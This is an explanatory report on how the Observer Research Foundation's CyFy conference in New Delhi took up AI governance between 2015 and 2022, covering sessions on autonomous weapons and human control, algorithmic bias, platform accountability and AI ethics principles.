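# AI governance debates at CyFy, the Observer Research Foundation's technology conference

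## What is CyFy, and how did AI enter its programme?

CyFy is a conference on technology, security and society that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, first held in 2013. Ministers, diplomats, military officers, company policy staff, academics and activists spend two or three days discussing how states and firms should govern digital technology, but they do not make rules or negotiate treaties there.

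ORF has close ties to the Indian state. It hosts the Raisina Dialogue with India's Ministry of External Affairs, and the Observer Research Foundation (2020) calls the event the country's flagship conference on geopolitics and geo-economics. ORF's chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, spent more than 25 years in the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service. Its president, Samir Saran, founded CyFy, according to the speaker profile in the Lowy Institute's *Technology, Order and Disorder*. In a welcome note that the Observer Research Foundation printed for a 2019 offshoot in Morocco, Saran wrote that the reason was that "emerging economies needed to have a voice and a platform" in arguments about cyberspace.

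### Origins, partners and size

The first edition was called the India Conference on Cyber Security and Cyber Governance. ORF ran it with FICCI, an Indian industry association, and its sponsors were the Bombay Stock Exchange and Raytheon, an American arms maker. In a brochure for the following year, the Observer Research Foundation (2014) put attendance at 250 on the first day and 150 on the second. The speakers included India's communications minister, its National Security Advisor and an Estonian minister who had helped handle a crippling cyber attack on Estonia. According to ORF, the conference led the government to invite ORF to join its Working Group on Internet Governance for three years.

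Later figures also come largely from the organiser. Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015) reports more than 55 speakers from 12 countries and 350 attendees at the second edition. ANI's news-agency report *ORF's 3-day conference kickstarts in New Delhi with digital future* (2022) gives 150 speakers, 37 countries and nearly 50 sessions for 2022.

Partners change from year to year. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation, announced in *CyFy India* that it would support one panel, on influence operations in cyberspace; the panel's title and description match one on the 2018 agenda. Qatar's Doha Forum became a partner in 2020, according to Gulf Times' *Doha Forum joins hands with Indian think tank* (2020). Neither announcement gives a sum. Companies such as Microsoft and Facebook supply speakers, and company staff have sometimes helped run the event. Mahima Kaul coordinated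 the 2014 edition as an ORF employee and later co-chaired CyFy while working as a policy director at Twitter.

Counting from 2013, the October 2018 edition was the sixth, not the fifth. Digital Watch called 2015 the third year. Palo Alto Networks' *CyFy*, an attendee's blog post, described the meeting of 3–5 October (the 2018 dates) as "in its sixth year". Saran's June 2019 note counted eight editions on two continents, which works out to six in India and two in Africa.

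### Formats

A typical plenary panel puts four to six people and a chair on the main stage for about an hour. ORF prints the panel's title and a short paragraph of questions in the agenda. Between panels there are keynotes and "spotlight" speeches, many by officials, and speedtalks, which are solo talks of about ten minutes. Lunches and dinners are also working sessions, with several running at once in smaller rooms and some open only to invited guests. The room matters when judging how seriously ORF took a subject, because a panel in the main hall usually has no competition, while a dinner panel competes with two or three others for the same guests.

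Other formats have varied from year to year. In 2016, ORF ran a closed-door policy simulation. At the 2019 meeting in Morocco, most lunch tables had a proposition to debate, including one that digital identity schemes "will usher in new tools for surveillance and control". In 2022, some panels started at 9:30 p.m. or later.

### From cyber security to "technology, security and society"

CyFy began with two subjects, cyber security and internet governance. ORF used "cyber security" in 2014 to cover attacks on networks and what states may do to each other short of war. Internet governance was the argument over who should run the internet's shared systems, above all the domain name system. The candidates were ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, and an agency of the United Nations. The 2014 themes included jurisdiction, counter-terrorism, privacy and the protection of critical infrastructure,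 but not AI.

The Observer Research Foundation's 2015 agenda, *CyFy*, does not mention AI. It still carried the subtitle "The India Conference on Cyber Security and Internet Governance". The likeliest place for AI was a panel on big data, but ORF's description of that panel covers e-government services, data integrity and privacy, and does not mention machine learning. Other sessions that year had already moved beyond the conference's two founding subjects, to online bullying and Uber's business model.

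The conference's name changed gradually. A 2016 session was titled "New Dimensions: Technology, Society and Modernity". The opening session in 2017 was "The Big Questions: Technology, Security and Society", and by 2019 "Technology, Security and Society" was on the cover of the agenda. The Palo Alto Networks post still used the old name in 2018, as did Saran's biography in the 2019 Moroccan booklet. In his welcome note to the same booklet, Saran wrote that it was "a misnomer to think of CyFy as a technology conference alone". This wider remit let the programme include gig work, film, start-ups and health, and AI entered it during the same years.

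AI entered CyFy through the security half of the programme. On 29 September 2016 the Observer Research Foundation (2016) scheduled an invitation-only dinner called "Sentient Technologies, Cyber Weapons and Autonomous Platforms". The printed description concerns weapons, particularly how much control people should keep over them. This is the earliest AI-related session in the surviving agendas, although the words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in that year's programme. They appear in 2017 in the description of a panel on gender, which briefly mentions concern about AI "becoming increasingly sexualised". The only 2017 session devoted to AI was another dinner on autonomous weapons, this time not labelled invitation-only.

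The guest lists suggest that weapons came first because CyFy already had a circle of people who worked on cyber conflict. The 2015 edition had opened with a panel on cyber arms control, and much of the early AI discussion came from people who had first attended for topics other than AI. Caitriona Heinl, a researcher on cyber policy, sat on the 2015 panel about weakened internet security, was due to attend the 2016 weapons dinner and chaired the 2017 one. John Mallery, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on the speaker list in 2014 and 2015, at the 2017 weapons dinner, and at dinners on military technology in 2018 and 2019. Sean Kanuck chaired the 2015 arms control panel as the US National Intelligence Officer for Cyber Issues, and chaired a dinner on biased algorithms in 2019.

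### How many sessions were about AI?

The table below applies the same rule to every agenda. A session counts as mainly about AI if its title or printed description makes AI, decision-making algorithms or autonomous weapons its central subject. It counts as a mention if it is about something else but its printed text names AI, machine learning, algorithms or autonomous weapons. A speaker's job title does not count, and a talk with no description counts only if its title meets the test.

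| Edition | Mainly about AI | Only mention AI | Place of the main AI sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, New Delhi | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2016, New Delhi | 1 | 0 | Invitation-only dinner |
| 2017, New Delhi | 1 | 2 | Dinner |
| 2018, New Delhi | 3 | 0 | Two plenary panels and a speedtalk |
| June 2019, Tangier (CyFy Africa) | 3 | 5 | Two plenary panels and a studio interview |
| October 2019, New Delhi | 1 | 3 | Dinner |
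| 2020, online | at least 1 | unknown | Speedtalk |
| 2021 | at least 2 | unknown | A panel and a youth town hall |
| 2022, New Delhi | 2 | 5 | A plenary panel and a speedtalk |

The 2020 and 2021 figures are minimums because they rest on announcements of single sessions, not a full programme. All the figures are also limited because an agenda shows what ORF planned and whom it listed, but not what anyone said or who attended. In 2016, ORF used asterisks to mark speakers who had not confirmed, including the IT minister, who was listed for the inaugural session. One of the four places at the AI dinner still read "Speaker TBC".

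The main-session column shows a jump in 2018 rather than steady growth. That year, the Observer Research Foundation gave AI most of the final afternoon, with a panel on AI policy and ethics at 15:20, a speedtalk on autonomous weapons at 16:35, and a panel on AI in armed conflict straight after. Both panels were in the main hall. In 2019, the New Delhi agenda had one session mainly about AI, and it was again at dinner.

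Under a looser rule for counting sessions as mainly about AI, 2018 would still be the peak among the New Delhi editions, and the dip after it would remain. The 2018 agenda has two borderline items that the table leaves out. One is a keynote titled "Black Box Warfare", which has no description. The other is a dinner on private technology firms and the military. Its description doesn't use the term AI, but it cites Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, in which Google took part. Counting both as main sessions would raise the 2018 total from three to five. The same rule would raise October 2019 to two, by adding a dinner on future warfare, and 2022 to four, by adding a panel on the algorithms that hold users' attention and another on cyberwar. The gap between 2018 and 2022 is wider when measured as a share of the agenda. By the table's original count, three of about thirty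 items in 2018 were mainly about AI, compared with two of nearly fifty sessions in 2022.

Events outside the conference probably explain much of the jump. ORF's 2018 descriptions refer to more than 20 countries that had set up AI task forces or strategies in the previous two years, and to a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons that had ended that August. AI had become a diplomatic subject, which gave a conference attended by many diplomats a reason to schedule panels on it. In October 2019, ORF used the main hall for other debates, including violent content online after the Christchurch Call, data ownership, and disinformation. The one session dedicated to AI, on encoded bias, started at the same time as the dinner on future warfare, so guests interested in AI had to choose between them.

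AI's place in the programme shrank in 2019 only in New Delhi, however. Four months earlier, ORF had held the second CyFy Africa in Tangier with Moroccan hosts that included a regional council and the country's industry ministry. That event had two plenary panels on AI in a single day, one on creativity and human identity and one on algorithmic transparency, plus a studio interview on autonomous systems. ORF seems to have moved some of the discussion to another audience rather than lost interest in AI, although the agendas do not show whether this was deliberate or depended on who was available.

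The 2020 edition, held during the pandemic from 12 to 16 October, was the first to meet online, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *CyFy 2020* (2020). The only AI session that can be identified is a speedtalk on AI and job creation in Qatar, which the Gulf Times announced in advance. In the conference journal, *Digital Debates*, Ray, Warjri and colleagues (2020) grouped that year's nine essays under work, trust in technology, and geopolitics. Their introduction discusses surveillance, home working and the power of technology companies but does not use the term AI.

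The evidence for 2021 is even thinner, but it suggests a revival. PSSI's *Dr. Jana Robinson at CyFy 2021* (2021) dates a panel on space security to 19 October, and the Observer Research Foundation's *ORF CyFy 2021 Inaugural Session* (2021) lists ministers from Estonia, Singapore and India. Two sessions focused on AI: the Observer Research Foundation's *Responsible AI* (2021), a panel on whether algorithms can be made to do good, and its *AI Youth Townhall* (2021), on regulating risk.

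AI returned to the main hall in 2022. The Observer Research Foundation's *Conform or #Cancel* programme gave 50 minutes of the last afternoon to AI ethics, and ten minutes the day before to AI in the justice system. The mentions of AI and related technology in the descriptions of five other sessions are more telling. A panel on Australian–Indian cooperation and a workshop on quantum computing mention AI, a late-night session on surveillance and a panel on the attention economy mention algorithms, and a panel on cyberwar mentions machine learning. The web page for the edition, the Observer Research Foundation's *Conform or #Cancel* (2022), also lists AI with robotics and quantum technology among the things that upset the military balance. If anything grew at CyFy, it was this habit of treating AI as part of some other problem. Even that trend is uncertain, since the 2018 agenda has no such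 mentions and the 2022 programme is much longer than the earlier ones.

### After 2022

Searches found no New Delhi edition between 2023 and 2026, which is weak evidence that ORF has stopped holding CyFy. They also found no announcement that it had ended. The last edition on record closed on 28 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI in these agendas means weapons, scoring systems and recommendation feeds.

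## What did CyFy's sessions on military AI debate?

CyFy's military sessions mostly debated how much a person must still decide when a weapon can find and attack a target by itself. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The definition depends on targeting, so it excludes a drone that flies itself to a valley and then waits for an operator to pick the target, and arguably includes a fixed gun that picks out and shoots down incoming rockets.

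People can keep control of such a weapon at three stages. Designers decide what kinds of object it may attack and whether its software may keep learning in the field. They can limit the anti-rocket gun, for example, to objects with the speed and path of a rocket. The commander who activates the weapon decides where and for how long it operates, and can choose to switch the gun on only while civilian aircraft are grounded. During the attack, an operator may be able to watch and call it off, but a rocket may leave only seconds to press a stop button. Control therefore depends more on the first two stages as fighting gets faster.

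International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, take precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot make those judgements. Biased data creates a similar problem that is harder to notice. If engineers train a target recogniser on footage in which most men carrying long objects are fighters, it will mistake tools for rifles in a farming district, and keep making the same mistake about the same kind of people. RUSI's *Lethal AI and Autonomy* (2018), a conference report from a British defence think tank, warned that autonomous systems could make bad decisions if their designers treated all available data as true.

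Putting a person in charge does not remove the risk. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*, an account of an event held during UN talks in April 2018, describes two fatal errors. In one, an operator wrongly classed an oncoming aircraft as hostile and attacked, killing the pilot. In the other, a special forces Predator drone falsely detected an ambush from a vehicle full of civilians. A speaker at the event blamed both errors on people misreading data that machines had gathered and then acting on it.

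The table gives the CyFy sessions on these subjects from 2017 onwards, with chairs included among the speakers.

| Session | Format | Listed speakers by sector |
|---|---|---|
| "Command and CTRL", 3 October 2017 | Dinner | Red Cross 2, universities 2, think tank 1 |
| "Black Box Warfare", 4 October 2018 | Keynote | Think tank 1 |
| "Private Sector Tech and Militarisation", 4 October 2018 | Dinner | Universities 2, think tanks and associations 3 |
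| "Human Control over Autonomous Weapons", 5 October 2018 | Speedtalk | Red Cross 1 |
| "Algorithms, AI and Armed Conflict", 5 October 2018 | Plenary panel | Universities 3, think tanks 2 |
| "War by All Means", 15 October 2019 | Dinner | Universities and research groups 3, military and NATO-linked bodies 2, non-profit 1 |
| "Cyberwar on Auto-pilot", 28 October 2022 | Plenary panel | Civilian university 1, military university 1, think tank 1, non-profit 1, security industry 1 |

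These advertised line-ups included no arms makers and no serving Indian officials or military officers, the people who would build, buy or use the weapons in India. Some may have been in the audience.

### The 2017 dinner

"Command and CTRL" took place six weeks before governments began formal expert talks on autonomous weapons. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In 2016 the treaty's member states set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The group's first meeting was postponed from August to November 2017, and 116 AI and robotics specialists wrote to the UN urging it to ban the weapons. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, was to chair the group.

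ORF asked the dinner panel to assess the emerging rules, their connection to existing controls on arms exports and proliferation, and what widespread use of autonomous weapons would mean for Asia. NewsClick's *As Lethal Autonomous Weapons Loom Large, Experts Call for Human Intervention* (2017) gives a detailed account of the discussion. Jeremy England, who headed the New Delhi delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), opened by saying that civilians had become the main victims of weapons over the past 150 years. Arun Mohan Sukumar, who ran ORF's cyber programme and was not on the printed list, called the expert group a "great start" but doubted that states would agree on rules before a "scary" event involving autonomous weapons.

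Neil Davison, from the ICRC's legal division, began by saying that there was no shared understanding of what an autonomous weapon was. He thought their distinguishing feature was that they moved the targeting functions to a machine. He suggested learning from missile and rocket defences, which already had some autonomy in targeting, and from self-driving cars. He argued that the duties in the laws of war belong to people and cannot pass to machines. The difficulty, he said, was the "uncertainty or unpredictability between when you activate a weapon and what ultimately happens". He wanted the expert group to start from those human duties and work out how states should develop the technology.

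John Mallery, an MIT research scientist, told the dinner that "the machine-human distinction is a red herring" and that the important thing was correct operation, whether by a person or a machine. He divided an autonomous weapon's functions into navigation, locomotion, sensing, target identification, target selection and the release of force, and argued that regulators had to understand each one. He thought sensing mattered far more than the part that delivers the force.

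These two positions lead to different rules. If Mallery is right, regulators should set error limits and test conditions, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers should pass. On Davison's account, a low error rate is not enough, because someone still has to make the legal judgement and answer for it. Mallery also gave a reason to be wary of relying on tests. He said engineers build a system around assumptions about where it will operate, and problems arise when it leaves those conditions. A weapon used in war is very likely to leave them.

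Mallery expected error rates to rise as the technology spread, because later builders would not do the hard engineering. No other reported remark came closer to addressing ORF's question about proliferation. NewsClick reports nothing specific on Asia, and nothing from James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who was on the printed list. Sukumar had raised the regional problem in earlier writing. *Towards Policy Clarity on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an ORF brief from December 2016, quotes his observation that no Asian country had declared its doctrines for cyber weapons or for weapons that combine software with physical force.

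The ICRC set out its position more fully outside CyFy, in *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* (2017), published the day after the dinner. It called on states to agree limits on autonomy in weapons and to decide what type and degree of human control an attack requires, first to comply with the law and then to satisfy ethical concerns. This wording left open whether the limits should be set by treaty.

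### Four items in two days

By October 2018 the expert group had met three times. The Cipher Brief's *Legal Limbo Leaves Killer Robots Off-Leash* reported that 86 countries attended the first meeting and that most wanted a legally binding process to keep meaningful human control, though distrust between states was high. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that governments then gave the group ten days of meetings for 2018, split into two sessions, and that the second ended in August.

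In its description of the session "Algorithms, AI and Armed Conflict", ORF called it "imperative" to define minimum levels of human control now that the year's meetings were over. It also asked which weapons already in use depended on AI, and how to resolve their bias and unpredictability. These questions were narrower and more practical than the one at the 2017 dinner. ORF assumed that there should be a minimum level of human control, which Mallery's argument puts in doubt.

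Searches found no record of what anyone said at the 2018 military sessions, so the speakers' views have to be inferred from other sources. Yves Heller, deputy head of the ICRC's New Delhi delegation, gave the speedtalk on human control just before the panel. The ICRC had by then held a round table in Geneva on the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its paper *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises that discussion, focusing on whether human control has an ethical basis. Heller very probably drew on the same position.

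The panellists had worked on different aspects of the subject. Dustin Lewis belonged to a Harvard Law School programme that had published a report on "war algorithms" and the legal effects of autonomy in armed conflict. In PHAP's *War algorithms and international law*, a 2016 interview for an association of humanitarian professionals, Lewis said aid organisations should care about the subject because they work in and around armed conflicts. Lydia Kostopoulos, then at a Berlin business school, had spoken to the CCW expert group in November 2017 about trust in autonomous weapons and their acceptance and availability. Acheson (2017), in *Losing control*, noted that the experts on military effects at that meeting were generally keener on the weapons than those on law, ethics or technology. Kara Frederick, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, joined a panel called "Accountable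 Autonomy: When Machines Kill" at ORF's Raisina Dialogue a few months after CyFy. According to the ICRC, the panellists there supported "meaningful human control" in weapons development. These remarks were all made elsewhere, but they suggest that the CyFy panel was more inclined to ask how to secure human control than whether it was needed.

Klon Kitchen's keynote the previous afternoon, "Black Box Warfare and the Need for a New Strategic Genius", may have offered a more military view. Kitchen was then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. A black box is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. ORF printed no description of the keynote, but the title suggests that it may have dealt with the judgement commanders need when they cannot inspect a machine's reasoning.

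Discussion at the dinner that evening moved from weapons to the companies that make the software. ORF named Google's work on the Pentagon's Maven and Amazon's Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can match faces. ORF described the use of such technology for national security as "underway and inevitable in the future". It then asked whether companies and security agencies should cooperate openly, with some public accountability, or leave the work to grey markets.

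That framing left out a third option, that a company could refuse the work. Nobody from Google or Amazon was on the list to say what work they would refuse. A year later, in their editors' note to the CyFy journal, Saran and Sukumar acknowledged the pressure to refuse, counting protests against military contracts among the reasons technology companies faced harder questions about their ethics than ever before.

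### From weapons to cyber conflict

In 2019, ORF's "War by All Means" covered autonomous weapons alongside cyber attacks that cripple whole organisations and social media that changes how people see a conflict. ORF asked whether this "civilianisation" of warfare would put ordinary citizens on the front line, or whether more precise weapons would save lives, and what regulations countries needed.

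The main humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is the claim that they are precise. A machine that identifies targets better than a frightened soldier could kill fewer bystanders. But Davison's worry in 2017 was about how the weapon chooses its target, and precision only helps it hit the target it has chosen. If the weapon wrongly identifies a bus as a target, greater accuracy makes the outcome worse.

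The speakers included Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and Koichi Arie, a lieutenant colonel at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Conn had covered the dispute a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Her guests, who included the former Pentagon adviser Paul Scharre and the AI professor Toby Walsh, discussed why countries found it so hard to agree and whether a ban was feasible.

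By 2022 the Observer Research Foundation no longer asked about human control in its session description. The description, for "Cyberwar on Auto-pilot", covered machine learning as a tool for making deepfakes, breaking encryption and getting into critical systems. The foundation asked whether such tools would upset the balance of power or entrench the strongest states, and how governments and companies could use them to keep cyberspace stable. The panel included an instructor from the US Special Operations Command's university and Jeff Moss, founder of the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON.

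The older problem remained, because cyber operations can be autonomous too. Software can search for a flaw in a program and write the code to exploit it, a technique called automatic exploit generation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, discusses the two subjects together. The same three stages of control apply, but the middle one is harder because malicious code, unlike a gun that a commander can confine to an airfield, may spread to hospitals and power companies that use the same software as the target.

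A panel the day before, "The Neutrality Paradox", returned to the role of companies. In 2018 ORF had asked about firms that helped armed forces. This panel, held after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, asked about firms that suspended essential digital services in wartime, and whether some of them should have responsibilities equal to a state's under humanitarian law.

### New rules or existing law?

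Nobody quoted from the 2017 dinner argued that the law did not apply to autonomous weapons. England spoke the next day at what appears to have been a separate event in New Delhi, held with an Indian defence institute. According to the ICRC's *New Technologies in Warfare and International Humanitarian Law*, he said that the weapons were not developing in a legal vacuum and that government experts broadly agreed on the need for appropriate human control.

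People who would rely on existing law argue from this that a treaty may add little if every attack must already meet the rules on civilians and a human must already answer for it. A treaty could also do damage if states wrote it before agreeing on a definition, for instance by outlawing rocket defences that protect towns. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had moderated CyFy's cyberwar panel, also moderated a 2025 debate that included an industry version of this argument. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Pre 10*, Benjamin Tallis of the defence company Helsing argued that autonomous weapons were an evolution of existing principles of military command and control.

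The case for new rules starts with gaps in existing law, which requires a commander to judge an attack but does not specify how long a weapon may run unattended or how predictable it has to be. Each state can set its own limits, and a state that fears falling behind has a reason to set loose ones. In the same debate, Austria's ambassador, Aloisia Wörgetter, called for binding rules by 2026, the date set by the UN Secretary-General, to prevent an arms race. Sukumar's forecast also supports acting early, since waiting for a frightening event means people will be harmed before new rules are agreed.

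Davison's argument is the strongest support for a treaty. If a commander cannot lawfully use a weapon whose effects are unforeseeable, existing law already implies some minimum of control, and new rules would specify that minimum. The threat of terrorists getting these weapons, which the 2017 open letter cited, is a weaker reason because terrorists would not sign a treaty. Export controls might do more to keep the weapons from them.

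The CCW decides by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up a treaty. CESCUBE's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Governance Deficit* describes the result as a decade of expert deliberation without a legally binding outcome. The Secretary-General's deadline was 2026. In March of that year, the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* still described a re-examination of basic principles of humanitarian law, while China and Russia put growing resources into weapons such as swarming drones.

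India has taken part in these talks without backing a treaty. In *Conflict, Rights and the Machine*, a speech for the ICRC at the Raisina Dialogue, Slim (2018) thanked the Indian government for its "global leadership" and praised Gill's chairing. But a chair has to look for common ground, so Gill's role is weak evidence of what India itself wanted. The 2016 ORF brief quotes India's representative in Geneva as saying states could not ignore the "inexorable march of technology", particularly technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2023 India voted against General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. Lele (2025) reports in *Algorithmic Warfare* that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told start-ups in October 2025 that algorithms and autonomous systems would fight future wars, and urged them to develop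 the technology.

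## What did CyFy ask about biased algorithms and AI ethics?

Skewed data can cause errors in civilian systems as well as weapons, and so reproduce a social hierarchy without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each commit 100 offences in a year. Police patrol the first group's streets more heavily, so they record 50 of its offences and only 25 of the second group's. A model trained on those records will estimate the rate of offending at 5% in the first group and 2.5% in the second, and so rate the first group twice as risky, although the true rate is 10% in both.

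This error is hard to catch. If auditors check the model against the next year's police records, it will look accurate because the same patrols produce the same pattern. If police then split their patrols two to one to match the scores, they will probably keep finding twice as many offences in the first group. Deleting the group label from the data helps little if the groups live in different districts and the data still includes addresses. To find the error, someone has to compare the records with evidence from outside the police, such as a survey of victims.

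### The dinner on encoded bias

ORF raised algorithmic bias at a dinner panel on 15 October 2019 called "Autonomous Societies: Encoding Bias". In the agenda, it predicted that black-box algorithms would increasingly mediate social, political and economic relationships, and warned that they could build existing hierarchies into those relationships. It asked which institutions, rules and technologies governments and communities should invest in to develop equitably. ORF took the spread of these systems for granted, much as it had when asking about military technology a year earlier, and did not ask whether, for example, a city should buy a scoring system at all.

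Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in cognitive science in Dublin, might well have done so. The other listed guests were Megha Arora of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments; Hanan Salam, a co-founder of the network Women in AI; Eileen Fuchs of Germany's interior ministry; and Trisha Ray of ORF. No account of their discussion has surfaced, but Birhane and Ray both published on the subject around that time.

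In *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, a blog essay about CyFy's June 2019 meeting in Tangier, Birhane complained that most of the ministers, developers and academics there accepted "ethically suspect and dangerous practices" with hardly any scepticism. Birhane wrote in a later academic version, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), that the few people who raised possible harms were "buried under the excitement". ORF had put algorithmic transparency and digital surveillance on the Tangier programme, but Birhane's complaint was about how the audience received such warnings.

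Birhane compares AI to a mirror that reflects an unjust society, and her African cases show that skewed records are only one source of prejudice. In Johannesburg, the surveillance company Vumacam runs software that flags "unusual behaviour" on camera. The people it flags are mostly black, and many are manual labourers such as construction workers. The prejudice here starts with someone's judgement of what is usual. Kenya's planned biometric identity scheme required a national identity card and a birth certificate to enrol, and some minorities have long struggled to get either. Officials would turn these people away at the enrolment desk, even without a biased algorithm. Those turned away would then find it harder to register a business, get a job or travel.

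Ray (2019), in *Formulating AI norms*, an ORF brief from the month before the dinner, discussed a recruitment tool that Amazon had abandoned. Engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained terms specific to women. Ray argued that some algorithms should carry a deliberate bias to make up for disadvantages that seemingly neutral rules can create. For example, a tool that looks only at experience and rejects anyone with a gap in employment would turn down an accomplished woman who took a year off to care for a newborn, even though the rule mentions neither sex nor children.

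In the policing example, that would mean lowering the first group's scores to offset the heavier patrols. To do this well, the designer would need to know how many offences the police had missed in each group. The designer would also be making a political choice about who deserves an adjustment and how large it should be. Ray gives a reason to worry about leaving that choice to companies, arguing in the brief that technology firms are unsuitable to lead in setting AI principles.

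### Who can hold a platform to account?

The next morning, in the main hall, "Accountable Tech, Accountable Boardrooms" addressed the companies' side of the problem. ORF argued that platforms increasingly provide, for profit, services such as transport and health that were once the state's job. It said citizens could hold a government responsible for bad services but had no similar remedy against unelected company executives. ORF asked whether it was time for "a new corporate ethic", and how communities could hold boardrooms accountable for harm. These remedies are quite different, because a board can drop an ethic it has adopted, whereas accountability requires somebody outside the company with the power to penalize it.

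Ray's brief describes what happened when Google tried the first remedy. In March 2019 Google announced an external council on responsible AI, with eight members from four countries to advise on products used worldwide. One member resigned within days. About 3,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, over the foundation's positions on immigrants and LGBTQ+ people. Google dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it. Ray thought the company was stuck, because it wanted outside advisers to help it regain trust, but the lack of trust drove them away.

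Paula Kift, who worked on civil liberties at Palantir, was more hopeful about reform in an essay for the 2019 conference journal, edited by Ray and colleagues. Kift noted that Uber had replaced its leadership after a series of scandals and that Airbnb had offered to cooperate with cities on tax. But the essay also lists bans on Uber, protests against Airbnb and a Californian bill to make ride-hailing companies treat drivers as employees. The companies changed while facing outside pressure, so their reforms are better evidence for the effect of that pressure than for a corporate ethic.

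ORF returned to the subject of platforms on 27 October 2022 with "Ghost in the Shell: Choice, Agency, and Algorithms", about the software that chooses what people see online. A recommendation algorithm typically estimates how likely a user is to click on or watch each item and puts the most likely ones at the top. It learns from behaviour, so a video that someone watched to the end and then regretted watching may count as a success. Users can only click on what the feed offers them, so the system helps to produce the data it learns from, as with the police patrols.

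According to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), platforms relied on opaque algorithms for profit, sometimes to users' detriment. ORF asked how to rethink the economics of attention so that users keep their dignity and create more than they passively consume. The panel included no platform employees, but earlier that day ORF's president, Samir Saran, had held separate conversations on the same stage with YouTube's chief product officer and the head of Meta in India.

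Better algorithms may not be enough. In the 2019 journal, Terri Chapman cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which true stories took six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The researchers attributed this mainly to human behaviour. False news was only part of what ORF asked about, but some users would still prefer to share false stories even if a platform made its ranking fully transparent.

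### AI in the courts

On the same afternoon, Sachin Malhan, co-founder of the Indian legal non-profit Agami, gave the speedtalk "AI in Justice or AI Injustice". ORF printed no description, and the title could cover tools as different as software that sorts case files, where errors waste a clerk's time, and software that scores defendants, where errors can keep someone in prison.

Chapman's essay deals with the second kind. American authorities have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, including when deciding on parole. Its predictions were correct only 61% of the time. Black people were more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, and white people were more likely to be wrongly labelled low-risk. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, Chapman wanted operators to disclose how often a tool makes each kind of mistake, as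 well as how complete and representative its data are.

The disclosures about data may matter more. In the policing example, error rates calculated from police records would not show the problem, because the records contain the same gap as the model. An outsider would suspect a problem only after learning that police had watched one group more closely.

### Principles or enforceable rights?

"Regulatory Subterfuge: Grand Narratives on AI Ethics", a panel at CyFy 2022, asked what kind of rules would prevent such harms. ORF noted that organisations had published more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles and frameworks but had not agreed on common principles or how to apply them. It asked whether to keep looking for a common understanding or to write principles for particular contexts. It also asked whether the grand declarations were "theatre", meant to escape responsibility for harm and avoid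 a rights-based approach, in which people have legal claims that courts or regulators can enforce.

The number probably comes from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that the group had collected more than 160 guidelines and that only ten had practical means of enforcement. Most of the guidelines came from Europe and the United States.

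These figures show that the guidelines were weak, but not that their writers were trying to avoid regulation. Haas and Gießler found companies, governments and civil society about evenly represented among the publishers. Campaign groups have little regulation to avoid, so the suspicion fits companies better. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan (2022) considered it fair for critics to see corporate ethics boards and company funding for ethics research as attempts to use ethics for the industry's benefit.

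The table shows whom ORF listed for the five sessions, including chairs and moderators.

| Session | Format | Listed speakers by sector |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous Societies", 15 October 2019 | Dinner | Business 2, universities and think tanks 2, government 1, non-profit 1 |
| "Accountable Tech, Accountable Boardrooms", 16 October 2019 | Plenary panel | Universities and think tanks 3, business 2, non-profit 1 |
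| "AI in Justice or AI Injustice", 27 October 2022 | Speedtalk | Non-profit 1 |
| "Ghost in the Shell", 27 October 2022 | Plenary panel | Non-profits 3, media 1 |
| "Regulatory Subterfuge", 28 October 2022 | Plenary panel | Universities and think tanks 2, government 1, business 1, non-profit 1 |

One official came from the German government and the other from the Swiss. The only two people from big technology companies were on the 2019 panels, and one of them, Microsoft's Kaja Ciglic, chaired the discussion of accountable boardrooms. So no company that had published AI principles was represented on the 2022 panel that asked whether such principles were a sham.

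Husanjot Chahal, a panellist from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, set out the evidence in an essay for that year's conference journal, the Observer Research Foundation's *The Current Landscape of AI Ethics*. The essay is the closest thing to a record of the panel's arguments. Chahal found that most AI ethics guidelines share five principles: transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. One review found transparency in 73 of 84 documents.

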